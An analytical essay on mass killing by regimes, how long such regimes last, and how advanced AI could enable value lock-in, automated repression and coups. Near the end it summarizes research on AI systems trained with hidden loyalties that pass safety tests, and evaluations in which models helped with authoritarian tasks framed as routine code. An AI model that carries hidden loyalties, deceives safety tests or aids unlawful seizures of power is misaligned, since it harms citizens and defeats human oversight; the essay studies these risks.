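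The gap between colonial wars and wars between states in how often civilians were targeted may be smaller than it looks. An earlier study by Alexander Downes, using a smaller sample, found that only 29 per cent of colonial powers had targeted civilians. MacDonald attributes his much higher figure to better coverage and to recent historical work that uncovered more abuses. That is plausible, but his figure for wars between states comes from Downes's older coding. If historians re-examined those wars as thoroughly, that figure might rise too.

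MacDonald attributes the violence to the weakness of colonial governments, which relied on settlers and local allies and were reluctant to restrain them. This arrangement has a lot in common with sponsorship. The estimated chance that a colonial power would target civilians was 61 percentage points higher in settler colonies than in colonies under direct rule, and 34 points higher where officials ruled through local authorities. When the town of Satiru in northern Nigeria rebelled in 1906, British officials stood by while their local troops massacred its residents.

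Perceived racial difference raised the estimated chance by 46 percentage points, although this result is less stable than the others and depends on which other factors the model includes. MacDonald illustrates it with two British wars in southern Africa. During the Boer War of 1899–1902, thousands of white civilians died of disease and hunger in British concentration camps. Liberal critics at home protested, and officials improved conditions. Black Africans also died in large numbers in separate camps, but the British public paid far less attention to them. When Zulus rebelled in 1906, colonial forces drove starving women and children back into the bush and used expanding bullets, which the cabinet had banned from use against the Boers. Britain still had the free press and parliament that had restrained the army in the Boer War, but few people used them on behalf of the Zulus.

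MacDonald cites an estimate that wars of colonial expansion killed 25 to 30 million people, 95 per cent of them civilians. Some of these deaths may already be in Althaus and colleagues' list. If none are, and if democracies were responsible for all of them, the democratic share of deaths would rise to 12 or 13 per cent and the totalitarian share would fall from 60 to about 54 per cent. Both assumptions are too harsh on democracies, since tsarist Russia, imperial Germany and Portugal's dictatorship also fought colonial wars, and many British and French ones took place before either country was a full democracy. Including colonial violence could therefore multiply the democratic figure several times over, but totalitarian regimes would still have the largest share.

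### Bombing and blockade

Democracies have also killed large numbers of foreign civilians in wars between states. British and American bombing killed roughly 400,000 civilians in Germany and at least 300,000 in Japan during the Second World War. Estimates of civilian deaths from the Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War range from about 400,000 to over 760,000. Together these campaigns killed more than a million civilians.

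Researchers disagree about whether democracies are more restrained than other states in such wars. Downes found that democracies were at least as likely to target civilians, especially in long wars of attrition. He argues that leaders turn to bombing and starving civilians when desperate to win or to limit their own losses. Voters can add to this pressure, because the soldiers who die are their relatives and enemy civilians have no vote.

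Deaths from blockades and sanctions are especially hard to count. In 1999 a UNICEF survey suggested that about 500,000 more Iraqi children had died since 1991 than earlier trends would have predicted, and critics blamed United Nations sanctions, which the United States and Britain had strongly supported. Later surveys found no such rise in child deaths, and in 2017 researchers concluded that Saddam Hussein's government had manipulated the data. Althaus and colleagues count famine deaths only if they were intended. That rule is hard to apply to blockades, because a government that cuts off a country's food imports knows that civilians will go hungry, whatever its stated aims.

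Bombing can also have political consequences that outlast the war. The historian Ben Kiernan argues that American bombing of rural Cambodia between 1969 and 1973 helped the Khmer Rouge recruit. Other historians give more weight to Vietnamese communist support and the 1970 coup against Prince Sihanouk. If Kiernan is even partly right, a democracy contributed to the rise of one of the worst totalitarian regimes without wanting it in power.

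### Sudan and Gaza

In two recent wars, governments and international bodies have made formal accusations that the accused deny. Both wars also raise questions about the responsibility of outside states.

Sudan's army has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, since April 2023. In December 2023, the US government determined that both sides had committed war crimes. In January 2025, it determined that the RSF and its allies had also committed genocide in Darfur, where they had killed men and boys because of their ethnicity. The RSF rejected the finding. It later captured El Fasher, the site of the massacres that the Uppsala researchers recorded.

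A United Nations panel of experts reported in early 2024 credible evidence that the United Arab Emirates (UAE) was supplying weapons to the RSF through Chad. The UAE denies it. Sudan accused the UAE of complicity in genocide before the International Court of Justice, but in May 2025 the court dismissed the case without examining the facts, because the UAE had opted out of the court's jurisdiction when it joined the Genocide Convention. If the panel was right, the UAE gave the RSF material help. The United States, which sells arms to the UAE, is less directly involved, and the charge against it would be failure to restrain an ally.

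Israel's elected government is accused of mass atrocities in Gaza. Hamas and its allies killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023, and by the end of 2025 Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 70,000 Palestinians killed in the war that followed. The ministry does not separate civilians from fighters. In January 2024 the International Court of Justice ordered Israel to take steps to prevent genocide, without deciding whether Israel had committed genocide. That November the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Prime Minister Netanyahu and his former defence minister, alleging among other crimes that they had used starvation as a weapon. It also issued one for a Hamas commander.

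In September 2025 a United Nations commission of inquiry concluded that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza. Israel called the report false. It says it is fighting Hamas rather than the Palestinian people, that Hamas operates among civilians, and that Israel has not deliberately starved anyone. The commission is not a court, and much of the legal dispute is about intent, which is hard to prove.

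The American role is better documented. Israel receives $3.7 billion a year in American aid, according to *Conditionality* by DAWN, an advocacy group for human rights in the Middle East. DAWN says the secretary of state can waive the human rights conditions on such aid and almost always does. In May 2024 the State Department reported that it was "reasonable to assess" that Israel had used American weapons in ways that broke international humanitarian law, but said it could not reach firm conclusions about particular strikes. President Biden held back one shipment of large bombs and let most other aid continue. The United States also vetoed several Security Council resolutions calling for a ceasefire. By the degrees set out above, the United States gave Israel material help and diplomatic cover, whatever courts eventually decide about Israel's conduct.

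### The debate over liberal responsibility

In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Althaus and colleagues' post, a Chinese-Indonesian doctoral student in sociology objects that they look for danger in the wrong place. The student argues that harm also comes from confident worldviews that seem rational and benevolent to the people who hold them. The United States presented liberal democracy as a path to freedom for everyone while it helped the Indonesian army destroy the country's left. Suharto then ruled for 32 years, and the student blames his regime for the corruption and weak institutions that Indonesia still struggles with.

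A co-author replies that the United States bears substantial responsibility for the massacres, and for other harms such as the Vietnam War and Pinochet's coup. But they blame fanatical anticommunism, which divided the world into good and evil and justified any means. On this view, the killings were a failure to live up to liberal principles, and those principles give us grounds to condemn them.

That kind of anticommunism doesn't explain the deadliest episode in the American row, although it was common in Washington. In 1971 American diplomats in Dhaka sent a telegram protesting their government's failure to denounce the Pakistani army's atrocities. President Nixon went on supporting Pakistan's ruler, Yahya Khan, partly because Yahya was arranging Nixon's secret opening to China. A fanatical anticommunist would hardly have wanted Mao's friendship enough to protect a government that was killing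 civilians. Nixon seems to have judged that a relationship with China was worth more to the United States than Bengali lives, and a government can make that judgement without an extreme ideology.

Another commenter, a liberal, points out that communists can use the same defence. Many communists condemned Stalin in communist terms, yet few liberals accept this as proof that communism had nothing to do with his crimes. The co-author answers that the two systems are built differently. Leninists meant to concentrate power in one party and remove the checks on it, so terror was a foreseeable result of their design. When democracies commit atrocities, they have to evade their own safeguards, which is why the CIA hid its operations from Congress and the public.

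The first half of that answer is convincing. The second half is true of many covert operations but not of most of the killing in this section. Parliaments knew about colonial wars, and newspapers reported the bombing of German and Japanese cities. In July 1966 *Time* magazine described the Indonesian massacres at length and called the army's victory "the West's best news for years in Asia". Safeguards can fail simply because voters and legislators don't mind what their government is doing to foreigners.

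Another commenter complains that critics blame the United States whatever it does. They accuse it of destabilising a country if it opposes a bad government, propping up a tyrant if it works with that government, and complicity if it does nothing. The complaint has some merit when a powerful state is accused of failing to restrain others, since it has some influence almost everywhere and cannot use it all. It has much less merit when a government sent weapons, money or lists of names to people it knew were killing civilians, because it could have avoided that responsibility by sending nothing. The same would be true of a democracy that supplied AI surveillance tools to a government it knew was killing civilians.

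## Whether regimes that kill also last, and what AI would change

The argument from past death tolls to lock-in also requires that murderous regimes last, or could last with advanced AI. In the last century, some lasted much longer than others.

| Regime | In power | Worst period of killing | What ended or softened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khmer Rouge | 1975–79 (under 4 years) | Throughout | Invasion by Vietnam |
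| Nazi Germany | 1933–45 (12 years) | 1941–45 | Defeat in war |
| Suharto's Indonesia | 1966–98 (32 years) | 1965–66, as he took power, and East Timor after 1975 | Economic crisis, protests and desertion by his allies |
| Soviet Union | 1917–91 (74 years) | The civil war, then Stalin's rule | Stalin's death softened it; economic failure, loss of belief and a split leadership ended it |
| Communist China | Since 1949 (77 years) | Mao's rule, to 1976 | Mao's death softened it; the party still rules |
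| North Korea | Since 1948 (78 years) | Unclear, because outsiders cannot inspect its camps | Nothing so far |

The Nazis and the Khmer Rouge fell quickly because they attacked enemies who could beat them. The Soviet and Chinese communist parties stayed in power for decades after their worst killing. North Korea has come closest to passing a totalitarian system from one generation to the next, though it has killed far fewer people.

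A party can also rule for seventy years while its policies change almost completely. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill thinks it matters much more whether values persist than whether a particular regime does. By that standard, Stalinism lasted about 25 years and Maoism about 27.

### Why revolutionary regimes last

The most relevant evidence on how long dictatorships survive comes from *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, the opening chapter of *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022) by the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way. The chapter lists 355 autocracies since 1900 and classes 20 as revolutionary. In these 20, a mass movement overthrew the old government by force, the old army and police collapsed or withdrew, and the new rulers tried to remake society.

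About 71 per cent of the revolutionary regimes lasted at least thirty years, compared with 19 per cent of the others. *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* (Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues, 2020) had already found this pattern in data from 1900 to 2015. Revolutionary autocracies in that study lasted nearly 40 years on average and the rest lasted 15, according to Inkstick's *Revolutions and Lasting Change Part II*. The difference remains after allowing for income, growth, oil wealth and whether a party, an army, a monarch or a single strongman rules. Even among regimes with a ruling party, the revolutionary ones were less than half as likely to collapse in any given year.

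Levitsky and Way explain this by what happens just after the revolution. The new rulers seize property, attack religion or try to export their revolution, which provokes civil war or invasion. Seventeen of the 20 revolutions led to a war of some kind. The war may destroy the regime, as in Cambodia. If the regime survives, its leaders stick together out of fear, its army consists of people who fought for the revolution, and its rivals are dead, in exile or powerless. Stalin removed 90 per cent of his top officers in 1937–38, but the army never moved against him. Only two of the 20 regimes, in Bolivia and Guinea-Bissau, fell to their own military.

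On this account, early killing can help a regime last. China's communists wiped out the landed gentry during the revolutionary war and land reform, and nobody with comparable local power was left to organise against them. But mass murder doesn't seem necessary. Mexico's revolutionary regime ruled for 85 years and Cuba's for more than sixty, and neither is on Harff's list. The economist Bryan Caplan goes further in *The totalitarian threat* (2008), arguing that totalitarian governments needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power, and used most of it to try to turn ordinary people into willing servants.

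These results call for caution, partly because Levitsky and Way judge an elite's cohesion by whether its members defect in a crisis, which comes close to measuring survival itself. Their definition also leaves out some of the most important cases. They exclude Nazi Germany because Hitler took office through existing institutions. North Korea, where Soviet occupation forces installed the government, is not on their list either, although it has outlasted every regime on it except Mexico's. They did check for revolutionary governments that collapsed too soon to enter the data. Among 219 autocrats who ruled for less than a year, they found only two such cases, in Finland and Hungary.

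Even if we accept the figures, they don't suggest that these regimes would last long enough for lock-in. If the risk of collapse were the same every year, a 71 per cent chance of lasting thirty years would mean a risk of about 1.1 per cent a year. A regime with that risk would have a 32 per cent chance of lasting a century, but only about one chance in 90,000 of lasting a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting that long, it would need a yearly risk about sixteen times lower. The case for lock-in therefore has to rest on what AI would change.

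### What ended them, and what AI could change

In extracts from his draft chapter, which he posted on the economics website Econlib (2005), Caplan asked whether totalitarian regimes had been short-lived by nature or by accident. If it was by accident, future rulers might learn from their predecessors' mistakes and stay in power indefinitely.

Caplan thought the main problem for such regimes was succession. After Mao died, for example, Deng Xiaoping let people return to fairly normal lives. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6*, Caplan adds that revolutions select for bloodthirsty true believers, so the outlook is bleak until the founding generation has died. AI might help to stop ageing, or give a ruler a successor that thinks exactly as he does. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s copying his own mind, or training an AI to imitate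 him closely, and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), the most detailed study of how AI could make institutions permanent, points out that copies of one person could end up in conflict, because people's goals are partly about themselves. This seems especially likely for copies of Stalin. The study also cites an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would have ruled only about four years longer if nobody aged. That suggests most dictators lose power for reasons other than ageing, but Stalin and Mao both died in office, so the average may understate the effect for rulers like them. A new ruler also doesn't always soften a regime, as Stalin's succession of Lenin shows.

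AI would help less against defeat in war, since a regime's enemies would have AI too. MacAskill sees two exceptions. If AI sped up its own development, a country with a small lead might soon become far stronger than everyone else. Or defence might become so much easier than attack that no state could conquer another. Nuclear weapons already give North Korea something like this protection, making an invasion like the one that removed the Khmer Rouge much less likely.

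The least speculative change is that AI would make a ruler less dependent on other people. Coups and elite splits are dangerous because a dictator needs officers, police and officials to carry out his orders. Levitsky and Way cite Serbia in 2000 and Egypt and Tunisia in 2011 as governments that fell because they would not or could not keep repressing protests. Automated forces that reliably obeyed the ruler would not refuse to shoot. Finnveden and colleagues argue that such forces would also be strong enough to defeat a rebellion that had no support inside the state. But anyone who gained control of the machines could use them against the ruler, so he would still face a threat from insiders, though only from a few.

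Economic failure alone has rarely brought down a revolutionary regime. China's Communist Party survived the famine after the Great Leap Forward, and Cuba's survived the loss of Soviet aid. Economic crises are most dangerous to a ruler when they turn his supporters against him. If AI meant he no longer needed those supporters, he could survive much worse crises. AI might also make his country rich enough to avoid them.

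Loss of belief was harder for past regimes to prevent. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith partly because they could see that people in the West were richer and happier. A regime could keep future leaders away from such influences, but then it would fall behind its rivals. AI could ease this dilemma by doing the regime's research, so the regime would no longer have to send its brightest people abroad.

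MacAskill suggests a more extreme solution, in which a government designs most of its future population, whether artificial or biological, to approve of it. Such a dictatorship would not need to be totalitarian, because it would have no reason to watch people who will never rebel. Existing believers might also alter their own minds to make their faith unshakeable. All this depends on technology that is much further away than automated police.

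Removing one of these weaknesses could make another worse. Caplan considers world government the main political danger because it would leave no free countries for people to compare with their own. But in Levitsky and Way's account, fear of powerful enemies holds revolutionary elites together. The rulers of a world state would have no foreign enemies to fear, so they might start fighting one another. Their best protection would again be to avoid depending on human supporters.

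### AI systems that enforce a founder's goals

A ruler who has dealt with all these threats might still change his mind, or his heirs might want something else. The proposed solution is to have AI preserve his goals. MacAskill describes how this could work for a government that already dominates the world and wants to make its constitution permanent.

The government trains an AI system to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It builds all military and police machines to obey the constitution and to consult this system in unclear cases. It stores copies of the system in many places so that no single disaster can destroy them all. The working copies will change as they learn, so the government periodically runs the stored original to check them. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution.

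Finnveden and colleagues explain why the stored goals need not decay. Computers can keep several copies of data and use the majority version when the copies disagree. If each copy independently has a 1 per cent chance of damage, a majority of three copies will be wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time, and a majority of five about 0.001 per cent. They conclude that a dominant institution with human-level AI could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

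They argue that lock-in is feasible, but say little about how likely anyone is to bring it about. They are confident about storing the goals and about defending an institution that already dominates the world. They are less sure that people can give an AI system the right goals and keep those goals from drifting as it learns.

If the system has slightly misunderstood what its founders wanted, copying it will reproduce the misunderstanding. Finnveden and colleagues reply that a dominant institution could take its time, use expensive methods of checking, and ban any competing AI. That is reasonable for an institution that is already dominant, but a regime that had just won a race for dominance might have built its systems in a hurry and would then be relying on them to hold on to power.

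Loyalty to old goals also becomes hard to define when the world changes. A constitution written today might not specify whether a copied mind can vote. Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting many fresh copies of the original system, giving them the facts in different orders and having them debate the question. If the copies still disagreed, the institution could choose a safe compromise and keep its systems away from the question in future. In the extreme, it could halt philosophy and technology altogether. But a civilisation that stopped inventing things too early might never be able to leave Earth, and so could not outlive the planet.

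A dictator may not want an AI system that enforces a fixed doctrine, because it would constrain him too. Stalin denounced fascism for years and then signed a pact with Hitler in 1939, which such a system would have stopped. Most dictators would presumably prefer AI that obeys them personally, but a regime built on personal obedience lasts only as long as the dictator does.

Fanatics are the most likely exception. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that people who are certain they are right will resist further reflection and try to lock in their current values. Levitsky and Way likewise describe revolutionary leaders as unusually willing to risk their own power for a distant goal. This is probably the best reason to connect the history of fanatical regimes with lock-in, though it concerns what such rulers would attempt, not how long earlier ones lasted. MacAskill thinks the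 desire for lock-in would extend well beyond fanatics, because a ruler who expected to live forever would want to secure his power for purely selfish reasons.

Critics object that history has always been in flux, so we should expect any order to break down eventually. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. This shows that past change doesn't rule out a stable future, but it gives no reason to expect one soon. His better argument, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity", is that a government could become permanent in stages. If it can secure itself for 10 years, it can use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40.

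Suppose the government has a 10 per cent chance of falling in each period, and each period is twice as long as the one before. It would have a 48 per cent chance of surviving seven periods, enough to last a thousand years, and a 17 per cent chance of surviving seventeen, enough to last more than a million. This works only if the government can halve its yearly risk of falling from each period to the next, and no past regime has come close to doing so.

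Estimates of the overall risk are little more than guesses. In a later Econlib post (2008), Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. He added that anyone frightened by his chapter was taking him too seriously. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 per cent, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation.

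The mechanism does not inherently favour murderous regimes. MacAskill's example of values that might persist this way is the liberalism of the American founders. If AI made lock-in possible, how long different kinds of regime lasted in the past would matter much less than who controlled the technology first.

### Indonesia after 1966

Even without advanced technology, part of a political order can become very hard to reverse, as happened in Indonesia. Suharto's New Order government lasted about twice as long as the average non-revolutionary autocracy.

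The New Order had one of Levitsky and Way's three sources of strength in full, because the army had destroyed its main rival, the PKI. In July 1966 the country's highest legislative body confirmed a ban on the party and outlawed the spread of Marxism–Leninism. Former political prisoners had a special mark on their identity cards, and the government kept many of their relatives out of the civil service, the army and teaching. Each year from the mid-1980s, schoolchildren had to watch a long film about the murder of the generals, and it left out the massacres that followed.

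Suharto lost power for ordinary reasons. The Asian financial crisis wrecked the currency in 1997–98, students occupied the parliament building, and riots in Jakarta killed more than a thousand people. The speaker of parliament, a longtime loyalist, asked him to resign, and fourteen ministers refused to serve in a new cabinet. He stepped down on 21 May 1998. Automated soldiers might have helped a ruler survive the protests, but they could not have restored the currency's value.

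Indonesia then became a democracy but kept the ban on communism. President Abdurrahman Wahid proposed lifting it in 2000 but gave up after Muslim groups and parliament strongly opposed him. The Constitutional Court struck down a law creating a truth commission in 2006. In 2012 the national human rights commission found that the killings and detentions had included crimes against humanity, but the attorney general did not prosecute anyone. In January 2023 President Joko Widodo expressed regret for the events of 1965–66 and eleven other cases of past abuse but did not formally apologize.

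Official treatment of the period has since become more favourable to the army. In November 2025 President Prabowo Subianto, Suharto's former son-in-law, declared Suharto a national hero. The same day, he gave the title to Sarwo Edhie Wibowo, who had commanded the para-commandos in Central Java in 1965. A new criminal code that took effect in January 2026 keeps it a crime to spread Marxism–Leninism, except for academic study.

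Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in as a sharp and lasting fall in the number of ways some feature of the future could turn out. In early 1965 a communist government in Indonesia was a real possibility. Sixty years later it is hardly imaginable, even though voters have replaced several presidents. The lock-in is only partial, since parliament could repeal the ban on the communist party at any time. But the killers' main political aim was to keep communists out of power, and communists have stayed out of power for almost three decades since the regime fell, which shows that the political results of mass killing can survive the regime responsible.

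### Brief and murderous, or mild and permanent

A regime that kills many people but soon falls poses a different risk from a milder one that lasts forever, and a ruler could pose either risk without the other. A government that killed 5,000 people a year would take between 380 and 700 years to reach Harff's estimate of 1.9 to 3.5 million deaths under the Khmer Rouge. No past dictatorship of this kind has lasted nearly that long, but a permanent one would eventually pass the Khmer Rouge's total.

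Duration also matters for harms other than death. North Korea has ruled a larger population than the Khmer Rouge did, and for about twenty times as long, so its people have spent roughly fifty times as many person-years under totalitarian rule. In MacAskill's scenario of a population designed to love its ruler, the government might never need to kill anyone. A ranking by death toll would then place it among the best governments in history, even though its subjects would be unable to want a different ruler.

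## Whether a ruler with advanced AI would still kill

Every murderous ruler so far has needed soldiers to do the shooting, officials to keep it quiet and workers to supply them all. The argument from history assumes that a regime like Stalin's would still do great harm if AI freed its ruler from needing these people. That isn't obvious. AI could remove the restraints that other people place on a ruler, but it could also remove his motives for killing, since a ruler whom nobody can overthrow faces fewer threats.

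A ruler tends to kill a group when T + V > C. Here T is how much safer the killing would make him, V is how much he wants these people dead for its own sake, and C is how much the killing would hurt him through mutinies, leaks, lost labour and foreign retaliation. AI could lower both C, which would make killing more likely, and T, which would make it less likely. It has no obvious effect on V.

The table applies the rule, with invented numbers, to a strategic ruler who doesn't care about the deaths themselves (V = 0) and a fanatical one who wants them (V = 4).

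| Situation | T | C | Strategic ruler | Fanatical ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious threat, human forces | 10 | 7 | Kills | Kills |
| Minor threat, human forces | 2 | 7 | Does not kill | Does not kill |
| Minor threat, automated forces | 2 | 1 | Kills | Kills |
| No threat, automated forces | 0 | 1 | Does not kill | Kills |

So even if killing is purely strategic, AI would not necessarily make rulers steadily less dangerous. A government might have automated police and soldiers for years before its last rival disappeared, and during those years it could risk killing people over threats that it would once have tolerated.

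### Before and after power is secure

Scholars who explain mass killing strategically, such as Valentino and van der Maat, think T matters far more than V. Althaus and colleagues think V matters most in the worst cases, so their theories make different predictions about the same rulers.

| | Before power is secure | After power is secure |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic ruler | **Strategic account:** high danger, because he has real rivals. **Fanaticism account:** some danger, but he kills only as far as it helps him win. | **Both accounts:** little deliberate killing, because he gains nothing by it. |
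| Fanatical ruler | **Strategic account:** high danger, for the same reasons as any other ruler. **Fanaticism account:** high danger, though he still has to keep soldiers and allies on his side. | **Strategic account:** the danger falls as the threats disappear. **Fanaticism account:** the greatest danger of all, because he can finally do what he wants. |

The theories differ most in what they imply about a fanatic whose power is already secure. On the strategic account, the dangerous time is while a ruler is seizing power and struggling to keep it, whereas the fanaticism account implies that the worst comes afterwards. Althaus and colleagues add that a fanatic who controlled a superintelligent AI might be able to do enormous harm without first controlling a state.

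Stalin's terror of 1937–38 is the closest evidence we have on how a fanatic behaves once he has won, and it favours the fanaticism account. But Stalin was less secure than a ruler with obedient machines would be. He depended on his secret police, and he had two of its former chiefs, Yagoda and Yezhov, shot. He also stopped the mass operations in November 1938, possibly because they were damaging the party, the army and industry. Automated police and factories would have removed that reason to stop, but he would also have had less to fear from the people he was killing.

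Better surveillance might not calm such a ruler. People under a dictatorship hide their opinions, so the dictator doesn't know how many of them hate him. An AI system that read everyone's messages could show him, and the number might be far higher than he thought. It might also show that hardly any of them were organising against him. That would reassure him if he feared plots, but not if he feared disloyal thoughts, so even the size of T depends partly on his beliefs.

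A strategic ruler can also do harm after winning. Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI risk, expects people to use future technology mainly for their own consumption. According to *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, this outcome is plausible but less worrying than fanaticism, because altruists could bargain with selfish people. A commenter replies that technology does not reliably make people kinder, since factory farming met the demand for meat more cheaply but did greater moral harm.

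A ruler who no longer needs people's work also has less reason to keep them alive. Patrick Wolfe, a historian of colonialism, argued that settlers who wanted land rather than labour tended to get rid of the people living on it. This fits MacDonald's finding that colonial powers targeted civilians most often in settler colonies. A ruler whose machines did all the work would be in much the same position as those settlers if he wanted his subjects' land for something else.

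### How much people restrain their rulers

Replacing soldiers with machines changes little if soldiers hardly ever refuse to kill civilians. Perkoski and Chenoweth have the best figures on this: governments committed mass killings in 92 of 135 violent uprisings (68 per cent) but only 40 of 173 mainly nonviolent ones (23 per cent). When a nonviolent movement persuaded some of the armed forces to defect, the odds of mass killing fell by as much as 88 per cent, enough to reduce a 30 per cent chance to about 5 per cent.

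In October 2000, several hundred thousand people gathered in Belgrade to demand that Slobodan Milošević accept his election defeat. Police and soldiers refused orders to fire on them. Many said they refused because the protesters were fellow citizens who posed little threat. The Serbian student movement Otpor had planned for this by befriending the police and keeping its protests peaceful.

A ruler who fears that troops will refuse an order to kill may not give it. Governments that have recently committed a mass killing are more likely to commit another, and Perkoski and Chenoweth suggest that one reason is that these governments already know their troops will obey. Automated forces could give a ruler that confidence before a first mass killing.

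The 88 per cent figure probably overstates what defections achieve, because soldiers are more likely to desert a government that is already losing. A single refusal may also achieve nothing. In 1989 Xu Qinxian, the general commanding China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The government imprisoned him, and other officers led the troops in.

People ordered to kill also seem to refuse less often when the victims belong to a group their society already despises. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning studied a German police battalion that shot about 1,500 Jews at Józefów, in occupied Poland, in July 1942. Beforehand, the commander offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen of nearly 500 men stepped forward. Others dropped out during the day, but Browning estimated that at least 80 per cent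 of those told to shoot kept shooting until the massacre was over. Automating the killing might therefore remove more protection from protesters in a capital city than from a persecuted minority.

Nazi leaders saw their shooters' distress as a problem, and from late 1941 they introduced gas vans partly to reduce it. Technology can therefore weaken a restraint on killing long before it replaces the killers.

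Leaks restrained the Nazis a little. In 1940 and 1941 they secretly gassed about 70,000 disabled patients. Word spread, and on 3 August 1941 Bishop Galen of Münster denounced the killings in a sermon. Hitler halted the gassings three weeks later. Historians disagree about how much the protests mattered, because the programme had roughly reached its original target by then, and doctors went on killing patients with drugs and starvation.

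Germany's need for labour protected some victims more than others. By early 1942 about 2 million Soviet prisoners of war had died in German hands, mostly of hunger, cold and disease. Deaths fell sharply after Germany began to need the survivors as workers for its war economy. Yet the SS kept killing Jews who worked for the army, over the objections of officers who wanted to keep them. In terms of the rule, the same rise in C saved many of the prisoners but few of the Jews, because the regime wanted the Jews dead much more.

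### AI in military targeting

Armies already use AI in ways that may weaken these restraints. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* on Lavender, an Israeli system that assessed how likely people in Gaza were to be militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects, and that the army knew it was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

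If the officers' account is right, people still approved every strike, but they did so too quickly to be much of a restraint. The public knows about it because those people later talked to a journalist, and a fully automated system would have had no such witnesses.

Suppliers can refuse too, but this does little if the customer can find another supplier. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off an Israeli intelligence unit from some of its cloud and AI services. *The Guardian* had reported that the unit was using them to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, and that officers had drawn on the recordings when preparing air strikes. The newspaper also reported that the unit had moved the recordings elsewhere soon after the story appeared.

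These cases suggest that C can fall well before AI replaces anyone, the situation in the third row of the first table. They concern an army at war under an elected government, so they are not evidence of what a secure dictator would do.

### Seizing power with AI

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025) explains how a very small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. Coup plotters have always needed many others to join in or at least stand aside, and advanced AI could remove that need.

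A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Or someone at an AI company could secretly train the company's systems to be loyal to himself. These systems would behave normally in safety tests and act on their hidden loyalty only once an army had deployed them. If they then helped to build the next generation, they could pass the loyalty on. The third risk factor is that a few people might have exclusive access to the most capable models for planning, hacking, persuasion and weapons design, while everyone else had only weaker ones.

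Any of these could help plotters take control of an army that already relied on AI. An elected leader could instead use AI to gradually weaken the courts, the press and the opposition until nobody could remove him. A company or a private group could build enough robots and drones to defeat the official army.

The report is about taking power, not mass killing, and some of these coups might involve very little violence. If hidden loyalties gave plotters control of a whole army overnight, opponents would have no time to organise, whereas they would have plenty if a group were visibly building its own army. On the strategic account, slower and more open attempts should therefore be bloodier, because the plotters face real rivals for longer.

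Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend auditing AI systems for hidden loyalties, giving several independent groups access to the best models, and buying military systems from more than one supplier. They also propose that developers train AI systems to refuse to help anyone seize power unlawfully, including a head of state or the developer's own executives. If this training worked, AI systems could restore some of the restraint lost when machines replace soldiers.

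### Whether AI systems would refuse

*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) notes that military subordinates often have a duty to question or disobey illegal orders, such as a command to harm innocent civilians. AI systems are not morally accountable as people are, but developers can design them to refuse orders too. It is harder to agree on what they should refuse.

In March 2026, the political scientist Andrew Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five leading AI models on 138 scenarios based on the methods of past authoritarian governments. When the requests were direct, Claude and ChatGPT resisted all of them and Gemini resisted most. Grok complied with half and DeepSeek with nearly 80 per cent.

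These differences almost vanished when Hall presented the requests as routine programming. All five models did nearly everything he asked, even though the surrounding code made the purpose plain. GPT-5.4, for example, fixed a bug in a database of citizens' social credit scores. Refusals were rare, though Claude declined to improve software for finding political dissidents and disrupting their activities. A government that automated its police would presumably send its AI systems thousands of small technical tasks like these and very few open requests to build a dictatorship.

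Developers can improve such results. Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, reports that Anthropic has adopted the test under the name "Undermining liberal democracy" and that a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, did better on it. The newsletter adds that new scenarios must stay secret, because a model trained on a test may do well on it without behaving better elsewhere.

Safeguards can also get worse from one version to the next. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* describes tests of whether models would try to persuade people on topics ranging from the merits of cake to joining a terrorist group. Safeguards had improved in the newer GPT and Claude models but had got worse in Gemini.

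*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test that covers more ordinary contests for power. It gave 24 models requests that specified no harmful or illegal methods.

| What the user wants | Refused |
|---|---|
| To gain power without taking it from anyone | 3.1% |
| To make someone else lose power | 14.5% |
| To gain power by taking it from someone else | 23.6% |
| – from an individual | 13.8% |
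| – from a whole society | 41.3% |

Models were therefore most cautious when most people stood to lose, but they still helped more often than not. Some of that help may be harmless, since ordinary politics and business also involve taking power from rivals. The odds of refusing a power grab were about twice as high when the user claimed to be an AI agent. Martorell and colleagues tested only first replies and switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. In a preliminary check of eight models, switching it on made refusals less common.

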